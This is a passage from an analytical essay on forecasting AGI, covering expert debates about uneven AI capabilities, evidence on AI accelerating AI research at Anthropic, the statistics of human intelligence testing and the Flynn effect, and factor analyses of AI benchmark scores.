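Under Reeves's definition, if nine abilities reach human level in 2028 and a tenth does so in 2045, AGI arrives in 2045. An index that averages the ten could be close to its human-level score for 17 years before that. The definition therefore clarifies the idea of AGI but makes an index less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive.

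The comparison with a child has a similar weakness. We know roughly when a child will overtake a chimpanzee because we have seen many other children grow up. Someone who had watched one baby for six months could not predict how many years that would take.

The parody was not meant to support a date, and someone could find it entirely convincing and still not expect AGI until 2100. In another footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues explain that they try to prove supersized machines are impossible, not just unlikely soon, because many of the academics who worry about such machines already accept that they are unlikely soon. Those academics think distant or improbable events are worth preparing for, and they approve of seatbelts for the same reason.

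### Weaknesses that never go away

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran started as an opponent and then helped Reeves work out the argument. A comment under the post, apparently Easwaran's, explains what they still disagreed about. It argues that AI systems, however skilled they become, will go on doing some things that look incredibly dumb to people and harm the systems' own interests. The systems may learn to avoid situations that expose these weaknesses, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. But a system that attempts something really big will run into some tasks that it does very badly.

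If that is right, AGI in Reeves's sense might never arrive, even after AI has overtaken people at everything important. Reeves partly anticipated this. He accepted that chimpanzees are smarter than humans in very specific ways, and added that they survive because humans let them. He is scared of AI acquiring the human ability to reshape the world, such as by irrigating deserts or engineering diseases. An AI system could have that ability and still have blatant deficiencies, so this is a separate threshold, which AI might cross much earlier.

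Easwaran also noted that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoid the term AGI and prefer to describe the particular capabilities that concern them. This makes forecasting easier, because researchers can design a test for each capability and track the results over time.

### Unlimited retries

Abram Demski argues that developers do not need a theory of intelligence. In the 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, he was replying to Mateusz Bagiński's comparison with arguments about AI safety, in which a pessimist keeps naming dangers and an optimist suggests a remedy for each. Bagiński thought the optimist should eventually conclude that there are dangers nobody has thought of, and that safety needs a systematic solution. By the same reasoning, he thought people who expect superintelligence soon should have a systematic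 understanding of intelligence.

Demski thought the two cases were very different. The first danger people miss in a superintelligent system could kill them, but developers who fail to make a model more capable can try again. He compared their work to whack-a-mole with unlimited retries.

Demski, for example, used to think that language models needed much more data than people because they had to memorise many cases where a person could use one generalisation. He changed his mind after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. The researchers reached about the level of GPT-2 by adjusting the models' design and training them repeatedly on the same text. Benson-Tilsen asked what this was supposed to prove, since GPT-2 was far worse than current models. Demski replied that the budgets were small and that a larger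 effort might reach the level of GPT-4.

Retries make eventual success more likely, but they do not show when it will happen. Suppose six major weaknesses remain and each takes two years to fix. Developers would need 12 years to fix them one after another, or two years to fix them all at once. Nobody knows how many weaknesses remain or whether two years is typical.

Developers also have to notice a failure before they can retry, and Benson-Tilsen argued that their methods reveal some failures much more readily than others. Evolution could favour a genetic change whose benefits took 20 years to appear, because it acted on the results of a whole life. AI training mostly rewards success on short tasks, and researchers test ideas in small training runs before they pay for large ones. Benson-Tilsen therefore expected AI to have an odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses, as developers made the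 easiest improvements first. Demski agreed with all of this. It suggests that the weaknesses developers fix first may be a poor guide to how long the others will take, though it does not refute his position.

### Automating the research

Demski's other reply is that AI good enough at AI research could speed up the search for everything it still lacks. He took this from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. If he is right, developers have fewer weaknesses to fix, and the forecaster using the formula above needs the latest date among a few abilities instead of all of them. Programming is one of these abilities, and benchmarks cover it well.

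Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but thought a speedup of much more than a factor of two was unlikely. He believed that most researchers never have the kind of idea that is missing, and that even a lucky one has such an idea once in a lifetime, after a long struggle. Giving people ten times as much spare time, he thought, would not produce ten times as many of these ideas. He also thought that OpenAI and similar companies were not working on them, so it would not matter if those companies worked three times faster.

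A little arithmetic shows what they disagree about. Suppose that AGI is *W* years away at the present pace, and that AI can do a share *f* of the remaining work *s* times as fast. The wait becomes

*W* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If *W* is 20 years and *s* is 3, the wait falls to eight years when AI can speed up 90% of the work, but only to nearly 19 years when it can speed up 10%. If AI speeds up that work ten times instead of three, the first wait falls to under four years, but the second is still about 18. Benson-Tilsen thinks *f* is small, so he is not very interested in *s*.

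Demski asked why AI research should resemble the fields in which progress depends on rare insights. In his experience, a programmer can usually sit down and find several improvements that together make an algorithm 10 or 100 times as fast. Rocket engines are presumably harder to improve, but an engineer who isn't a genius might still do it several times in a career. He thought progress was easier in fields where people had not yet tried all the obvious improvements, where related technologies were getting better, and where researchers could quickly see whether an idea worked. All three conditions seemed to him to favour AI.

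Demski also imagined Benson-Tilsen defending his refusal to treat past AI progress as a guide by saying that nobody expects advances in linguistics to solve problems in physics. Demski replied that such an expectation would be much more plausible if linguists grew excited about physics and started trying hard to do it. This is a fair point about effort, but effort helps most when people can tell whether they are getting closer, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that they can tell from benchmarks.

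### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2025 the two could only guess how much AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* now provides some evidence. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews.

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence they could publish came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

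METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

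Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. By the formula above, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and did nothing for the rest, the company's overall pace would only double.

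Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index that Anthropic uses to track automation. By August 2026, Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight, in 26% of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. It was not fully autonomous in any area. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

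METR's findings support Demski's view that AI can accelerate AI research while it still has many weaknesses, but they do much less to settle the argument about AGI. Benson-Tilsen doubted that the pace of research leading to AGI would more than double, and he expressly made no claim about how fast the companies could do what they were already doing. METR measured progress on that existing work, at one company. A doubling there is consistent with his view unless the extra work is producing the kind of idea he thinks is missing.

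METR warned that the index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, and was less sure how far the acceleration extended to broader and less well-specified work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. On the other hand, growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and further automation could speed up progress again. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

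Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to take its judgement seriously.

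The assessment also shows how hard it can be to tell when AI has crossed a defined threshold. Anthropic had set itself a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one year. In August, it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Two months later, METR's best estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, with a range that extended well to either side. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably crossed it already.

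Some forecasters have since extended the new figures towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put this less than a year away. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These forecasts have a clearer endpoint than forecasts of AGI, because everyone knows what 100% automation means. But the last few per cent may be the hardest to automate, and Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than benchmark trends imply. Even with full automation, AI would be doing the research that Anthropic does now, and Benson-Tilsen thinks most of that is the wrong research.

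## Evidence from human intelligence testing

Psychologists have been putting people's intelligence on a single scale for more than a century. Their results partly support the forecasters, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But average scores rose for most of the twentieth century, and psychologists who studied the rise have struggled to say what improved.

### Spearman's general factor

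Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, found that children who got good grades in one school subject tended to get good grades in the others. Researchers have since found the same pattern, called the positive manifold, in mental tests of almost every kind and in many populations. Spearman attributed it to a general factor, *g*, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy.

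A general factor is the one statistical dimension that best summarises scores on many tests. It accounts for more of the variance, the differences between people's scores, when the tests correlate more strongly. If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the simplest kind of general factor takes a share of

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, their first principal component explains 46% of the variance in scores. Correlations in real sets of tests vary more, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the typical share at 40–60%. The rest reflects narrower abilities and measurement error.

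The choice of tests makes little difference to how people rank. Krakauer cites a comparison in which the general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlated at over 0.95. *g* also strongly predicts how far people go in education, how well they do their jobs and how healthy they are, though it leaves much of the variation in these outcomes unexplained. If test scores correlated with job performance at 0.5, for example, they would account for only 25% of the variance in job performance, because the share explained is the square of the correlation. An employer who could have only one measure of each applicant's abilities would still have good reason to choose *g*.

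### Why a general factor need not be one cause

*Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes how the discovery of *g* led to the view that it was a single, innate cause of people's test scores. But a factor can also be just a summary of the scores. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. Several thermometers agree because the same temperature acts on all of them. An economic index also summarises many figures, but it is a result of companies' success rather than its cause.

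Researchers have suggested that *g* is processing speed, working memory or brain size, but after a century of work they have not agreed on any of these.

Godfrey Thomson proposed a different explanation in 1916. In his sampling model, every test draws on many small mental processes, and scores correlate because any two tests have some processes in common. Suppose there are only three processes, A, B and C, which vary independently and equally between people, and that each of three tests uses two of them:

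- Test 1 = A + B
- Test 2 = B + C
- Test 3 = A + C

Any two tests share one process, so they correlate at 0.5. By the formula above, the general factor accounts for 67% of the variance, more than it usually does in real tests. Yet this imaginary mind has no general ability, and no process contributes to all three tests.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to the sampling model because some very narrow tests, which should draw on few processes, are closely related to *g*. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to need much the same processes, but scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly, while some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly. Brain damage can also destroy one specific ability, whereas the model seems to predict broader harm. Van der Maas and colleagues were not sure that all of these findings were robust, and thought the model was too plausible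 to dismiss, since it seems impossible to design a test that uses only one mental process.

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) had earlier proposed the mutualism model in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. In this model, separate abilities become correlated because they help each other grow. A child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, which then make the child's memory more efficient. They compared the mind to a lake. Lakes with cleaner water might also have more plants and more kinds of fish, but biologists could explain this by how the parts of a lake affect one another, without a hidden "lake factor".

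In the model, each ability *x*ᵢ grows quickly at first and then levels off:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the ability's growth rate, *K*ᵢ is the level it would reach by itself, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

so each ability ends at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. Take two abilities, each of which adds a fifth of its level to the other. Someone whose limits are both 10 reaches 12.5 on both. If the limit on the first ability were 14, that person would reach 16.7 on the first and 13.3 on the second, although the second limit is still 10. Among many people whose two limits are unrelated and equally variable, the abilities would end up correlating at about 0.38.

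In its simplest form, the mutualism model implies exactly the same correlations as a single general cause, so researchers have to follow people as their abilities develop to tell the two apart. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies made greater gains in reasoning, and those who reasoned better made greater gains in vocabulary. The mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model based on *g*. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. This is good evidence that abilities help each other develop, but they could also share a common cause, and both studies followed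 only two abilities.

The three explanations predict different effects when part of the mind improves. If *g* is a single cause, anything that raises it will raise every ability. In the sampling model, improving a process helps only with the tasks that use it. In the mutualism model, the benefit spreads to other abilities, but may be small for distant ones. A forecaster who knows only that people's scores correlate cannot tell which of these effects to expect.

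### A century of rising scores

The publishers of IQ tests set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. From time to time they test a new sample and reset the average to 100. In the 1980s James Flynn noticed that people who took both an old and a new version of a test scored lower on the new one. The people in the newer sample must have performed better and so set a higher standard. Researchers have also given the same test to successive generations and found that later ones score higher. This rise is called the Flynn effect.

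Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, estimate that IQ scores rose by about three points a decade over at least the twentieth century. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports gains of seven or eight points a decade for some countries. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. They found that scores rose about twice as fast on tests of fluid intelligence (unfamiliar problems) as on tests of crystallised intelligence (stored knowledge).

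The table extends their rates backwards from an average of 100 in the year 2000.

| Kind of test | Points gained per year | Implied average in 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 0.41 | 59 |
| Spatial | 0.30 | 70 |
| Full IQ test | 0.28 | 72 |
| Crystallised | 0.21 | 79 |

An average of 72 would mean that about 45% of people in 1900 had an IQ below 70, a common cut-off for diagnosing intellectual disability. If we extend the same line further, the average IQ reaches zero in about 1643. (The calculation treats IQ points as equal units, which is doubtful.)

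Nearly half the adults of 1900 can't have been intellectually disabled in their everyday lives, since they ran farms, factories and governments. Flynn, in *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), argued that they reasoned well about practical matters but had little practice with the abstract categories that earn marks on an IQ test. His best-known example is a question about what dogs and rabbits have in common. An American in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals.

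If Flynn is right, scores rose by about 28 points partly because people adopted a new habit of thought. That habit is valuable, especially in science, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that people had improved equally at everything.

### What improved

Psychologists have tested whether the gains were in *g*. Each subtest of an IQ test has a *g* loading, which is how strongly it correlates with the general factor. If only *g* had risen, the subtests with the highest loadings should show the largest gains. *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2013) combined results from 16,663 people and estimated a correlation of −0.38 between loadings and gains, meaning that subtests with higher loadings tended to show smaller gains.

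Giangrande and colleagues analyzed subtest scores from 1,187 children in and around Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive versions of the same IQ test between 1957 and 1999. They compared children born at different times and found that IQ rose by 3.05 points a decade. On the same scale, scores on Coding, a subtest in which children copy symbols against the clock, rose by 5.2 points a decade, while Vocabulary scores did not change significantly. Predicting Vocabulary scores from the overall trend would therefore have overestimated them.

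They then allowed for the rise in *g*, which they estimated at 3.1 points a decade. Score changes on eight of the 11 subtests still differed from what the subtests' loadings implied. Coding scores rose by 3.25 points a decade more than expected, and Vocabulary scores by 3.25 points less. Most of the differences were smaller, so a rise in *g* describes the data roughly but not exactly. The model also fitted poorly on several statistical measures, perhaps because it included only one general factor.

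A test also may not measure the same thing in every generation. Psychologists call a test measurement invariant if people with the same underlying ability get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. If schools began to use puzzles like those in IQ tests, a student in 1999 could outscore an equally able student from 1967 just by having seen such puzzles before.

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) checked five tests, including a Dutch version of a widely used adult IQ test with scores from 1967 and 1999. They concluded that the tests were not measurement invariant, meaning they did not measure the same abilities in the same way across generations, although the bias affected only some of the subtests. Part of the rise in scores may reflect a rise in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure, but researchers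 therefore can't assume that all of it does. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* adds that researchers can now predict which questions within a single kind of test will show the largest gains, which would be odd if people had only become better at what the test measures.

### Comparing people and tracking change

In the example with three processes, *g* can describe people well in every generation and still give the wrong idea of what changed between generations. Suppose every child in a new generation is six points better at A and no better at B or C. Scores rise by six points on Tests 1 and 3, and the total rises by 12.

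Because every child gained the same amount, the differences between them are unchanged. The tests still correlate at 0.5, the general factor still accounts for 67% of the variance, and the total still ranks the children just as well. But someone who took the 12 points for a gain in general ability would wrongly expect the new generation to do better on Test 2.

Changes in the correlations are not a reliable guide either. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores rose in Austria between 2005 and 2018 while the positive manifold weakened. Giangrande and colleagues warn that the strength of the correlations does not reveal whether the average level of *g* rose or fell, because it also depends on other things, such as how much scores vary for reasons specific to each subtest.

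Factor analysis finds patterns in how people differ, so it also cannot detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree, even if every test depends on it. Nearly all children, for example, can learn new words from hearing them a few times. An IQ score is a good guide to what a person can do partly because test-takers already share abilities like this. A machine with the same score might lack them.

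Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish explaining why people differ in an ability from explaining how the ability works. Differences in training may largely explain why some people play chess better than others, but they do not explain how anyone chooses a move. Similarly, a general factor in people's test scores does not mean that the brain contains a single module for general intelligence. The general factors that researchers have found in AI benchmark scores also describe differences between the systems tested.

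### Real gains and recent declines

Some psychologists have called the Flynn effect "hollow" because the gains do not follow *g*. Giangrande and colleagues reject this, arguing that *g* is one useful index of intelligence, not intelligence itself, so people can become more capable even if their gains don't match its loadings. The harm from iodine deficiency and brain injury doesn't track *g* exactly either, and nobody calls it hollow. In their view, better living conditions raised ability generally, while modern societies rewarded specialising and so raised some abilities more than others.

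The Flynn effect is good evidence that uneven progress can matter. It also offers some support for extending trend lines. A forecaster in 1930 who expected American IQ scores to keep rising would have been right for decades, even without knowing why scores were rising or what the tests measured.

Elsewhere the rise has slowed, stopped or reversed. According to *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise*, the Danish average rose from the early 1960s, peaked in the early 1990s and then began to fall. Researchers have since reported declines in Norway and in some American data. Better nutrition, medical care and schooling are among the most common explanations for the rise. Their benefits may have reached a limit, which could explain why scores stopped rising but not why they fell.

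Changes in what a test measures could produce a false decline as easily as a false rise. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) allowed for this in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* and still found a decline in German secondary-school students' reasoning with figures and shapes. Such reasoning is a form of fluid intelligence, where the gains of the twentieth century had been largest.

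## Factor analyses of AI benchmark scores

Researchers have applied the methods of intelligence testing to AI, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. They nearly always find that scores on different benchmarks are positively correlated (a "positive manifold"), and usually that one factor accounts for much of the difference between models. Epoch AI cites this correlation as its reason for placing every model on a single scale. The correlation has several possible causes, which lead to different forecasts.

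### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks use different units, so researchers first rescale each column to have an average of zero and a variance of one. Then they calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. Three benchmarks that all correlate at 0.8 would give this:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
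|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Programming | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Science | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that captures the most variance. Here the best weights are equal, and each row of the table adds up to 2.6, which is the first eigenvalue, the amount of variance the component accounts for. The total variance is 3, one unit for each benchmark, so the first component accounts for 87% of it. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.2 each. For *K* benchmarks that all correlate at *r*, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*, and dividing it by *K* gives the same share as the earlier formula for human tests.

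This calculation doesn't show why the benchmarks correlate. A single underlying ability could produce the 87%, and so could overlapping skills, as in Thomson's model of human intelligence. Developers might also work on mathematics, programming and science separately but improve all three every year, a possibility that hardly arises with people.

Factor analysis is closely related to this method. It separates the variance that benchmarks share, called common variance, from the variance specific to each one, which might come from confusing instructions or errors in the answer key. Some studies report the share of common variance that a factor explains, while others report the share of total variance that a component explains, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

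Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. Under Kaiser's rule, they keep any factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning it accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. Parallel analysis is usually stricter. It compares the eigenvalues with those from random tables of the same size, because even random columns correlate a little by chance, especially when the table has few rows. Researchers then keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all of the random ones.

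### One large factor

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. According to Krakauer, they interpreted this as a sign of achievement rather than intelligence, because the factor resembled stored knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence. Achievement could produce correlated scores because a student who has studied every subject on the syllabus will do well in all of them.

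Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a larger sample from the same public leaderboard, covering 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of task. The tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection on which earlier models had failed to beat the average human. They include solving logic puzzles, detecting sarcasm and working out what shape a piece of drawing code produces. Every pair of tasks correlated positively, though the correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. The largest of five factors accounted for 72% of the common variance.

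Kearns also reports that Ilić and Gignac expected to find separate factors for fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge, as psychologists do in people. They could not get such a model to fit. The model that did fit had a general factor behind every test and one smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

The models in those two studies were mostly small by current standards. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, repeated the analysis with the leading models on a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The main results are based on the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

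All of the correlations were again positive, and the average rank correlation, which compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores, was 0.79. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the parallel analysis threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the analysis kept one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. These results mostly follow from the average correlation, so they add little evidence for a general factor beyond it. For 12 benchmarks that all correlate at 0.79, the formula above gives a first eigenvalue of 9.7.

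AI models tend to rank similarly even on benchmarks of quite different kinds. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

A general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores. A higher share among AI models doesn't mean that they have more general intelligence than people, because the samples are so different. Psychologists usually compare people of about the same age, while an AI leaderboard includes both small, old models and large, new ones. If psychologists tested everyone from toddlers to adults together, vocabulary and arithmetic would correlate very strongly, and both would correlate with shoe size, because all three increase as children grow up.

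### The effects of size and release date

Epoch AI warns that correlations will be higher when benchmarks cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Release date alone could produce a large first component. Suppose that newer models do better on each of five benchmarks, that release date accounts for 60% of the variance on each, and that nothing else connects them. Each benchmark then correlates with release date at √0.6, and any two benchmarks correlate at √0.6 × √0.6 = 0.6. The first component would account for 68% of the total variance.

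The 60% is realistic. Krakauer found that release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of five well-known benchmarks.

Three studies allow for this by predicting each score from the model's size or release date and then analysing the residuals, which show how far each model scored above or below the prediction.

| Study | Adjusted for | Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
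| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

A substantial general factor remains in all three, so neither size nor date can fully explain it. In Krakauer's data on 19 models, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive after the adjustment. A model that was unusually good at mathematics for its release date also tended to be unusually good at programming.

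The size of the reduction is less certain. Zhu estimated a fall of 14.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. When the analysis included only one configuration of each model, which left 89 models, the first factor's share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points.

Kearns reported a larger change, which came from rescaling the scores. The largest factor's share of common variance fell from 72% to 41% in a factor model that included size, and Kearns concluded that the original factor had largely been a proxy for size. But this factor model also used a different scale for the scores, which allowed for guessing and stretched out differences near the top and bottom. When Kearns used the new scale without including size, the share was also 41%. In Zhu's data, a similar change of scale raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. Because rescaling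 the scores can change this percentage so much, it is a poor measure of how general AI models are.

Zhu had misread Kearns's result in the same way when planning the later study, and so had predicted that adjusting for date would lower the first factor's share by at least 15 points. The estimated drop was 14.9 points, and Zhu reported the prediction as not met.

Adjusting for date removes real progress as well as a source of error, because newer models have better data, algorithms and training. The adjusted figures are useful to a company that is choosing between models released in the same month and wants to know whether the best one at science is also likely to be the best at programming. A forecaster is more interested in whether abilities will keep improving together, and their common rise over time is direct evidence that they have done so. But the benchmarks all cover the same few years,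 so 12 scores that rose together during one burst of investment are much weaker evidence than 12 separate cases would be.

### Studies that find several factors

Other researchers have found more than one factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The factors were moderately correlated and together explained 82% of the variance. Larger models did better on all three.

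Burnell and colleagues' most useful result for the compression objection concerns instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and answer questions. Instruction-tuned models tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) but were worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). An index that averaged the two abilities would have hidden both effects. The evidence is thin, however, because 29 models are few for so many tasks. The factor model scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. A check using a Bayesian method that works better with small samples produced the same three broad groups.

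Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors included long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with almost equal Chatbot Arena ratings (1322 and 1316) had noticeably different strengths, so a user could have good reason to prefer one of them for a particular job.

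The result from Maimon and colleagues does not contradict the studies that found a single factor. They chose the number of factors with Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, and they assumed that the factors were uncorrelated. As Zhu explains, this assumption spreads any general factor across several others, so it cannot appear as one large factor.

Maimon and colleagues say that eight is not the uniquely correct number of factors. The factors were fairly stable, and all eight reappeared when the researchers left out 30% of the models at random. But the evidence for some of them is weak. No task loaded above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgement. The researchers also used language models to suggest the factors' names.

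Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller departure from a single dimension in the data behind Epoch AI's own index. The first component explained about half of the variance and gave positive weights to all the main benchmarks. The second, which was only borderline significant, was high for models that were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using scores from similar models, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

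*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers to individual questions instead of total scores, using over 4,000 models and six benchmarks. It compared six possible factor structures and adopted one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure predicted held-out answers more accurately than a general factor alone. Psychologists often describe human abilities in a similar way, with a general factor and narrower ones, so the evidence does not require choosing between one ability and many.

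The same study shows why a very large sample can be less informative than it looks. Many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few original models. If hundreds of entries descend from one model, they will share its strengths and weaknesses, so their scores are far from independent. Hardy and colleagues also found that some questions were more closely related than any of the six structures could explain, and that as models grew, their scores could rise on one benchmark and fall on another.

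### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer asked how the general factor had changed over time, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the general factor was strongest when every developer was building larger models in much the same way, and that it weakened as developers began to specialise and release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, an index will become less informative about individual abilities as the field develops.

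This is plausible, but the last group is too small to support it. Krakauer ran a version of parallel analysis that shuffles the scores at random. With seven models, the first component of the shuffled scores reached 64% about one time in 20, and with four models it would do so more often. The test cannot be applied to a group of four, so the apparent second factor in that group only describes those models. The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, and adding a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, gives a similar fall from 92% to 77%. But each figure comes from only seven or eight models. The best models were also nearing the maximum on the easier benchmarks by then, which can weaken correlations even if the underlying abilities are still improving together.

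Krakauer then removed the first component to see what remained. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer took this to mean that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. The arithmetic does not support that conclusion. If *K* benchmarks all correlate equally, removing their first component always leaves correlations of

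−1 / (*K* − 1)

For five benchmarks this is −0.25, almost exactly the average Krakauer found. It would appear even if there were no trade-offs between abilities.

Competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, but school arithmetic and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. This suggests that difficult reasoning and routine step-by-step work are partly separate abilities, although only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks.

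### Zhu's split verdict on economic benchmarks

Forecasters often care most about paid work, so it matters whether benchmarks that imitate such work measure anything that academic tests miss. Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks imitate paid work. GDPval compares models' work on professional assignments, Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of command-line tasks, and the other two test whether an agent can use tools correctly, in one case to handle banking requests. Zhu tested these four benchmarks in two ways and got different results.

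Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks formed a separate factor. They did not, because parallel analysis kept only one factor after the adjustment for release date. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most strongly on the same one, but so did a test of factual knowledge and a harder set of command-line tasks that Zhu had classed as scientific coding. That factor also correlated at 0.67 with one of the other two, so it was hardly a distinct ability.

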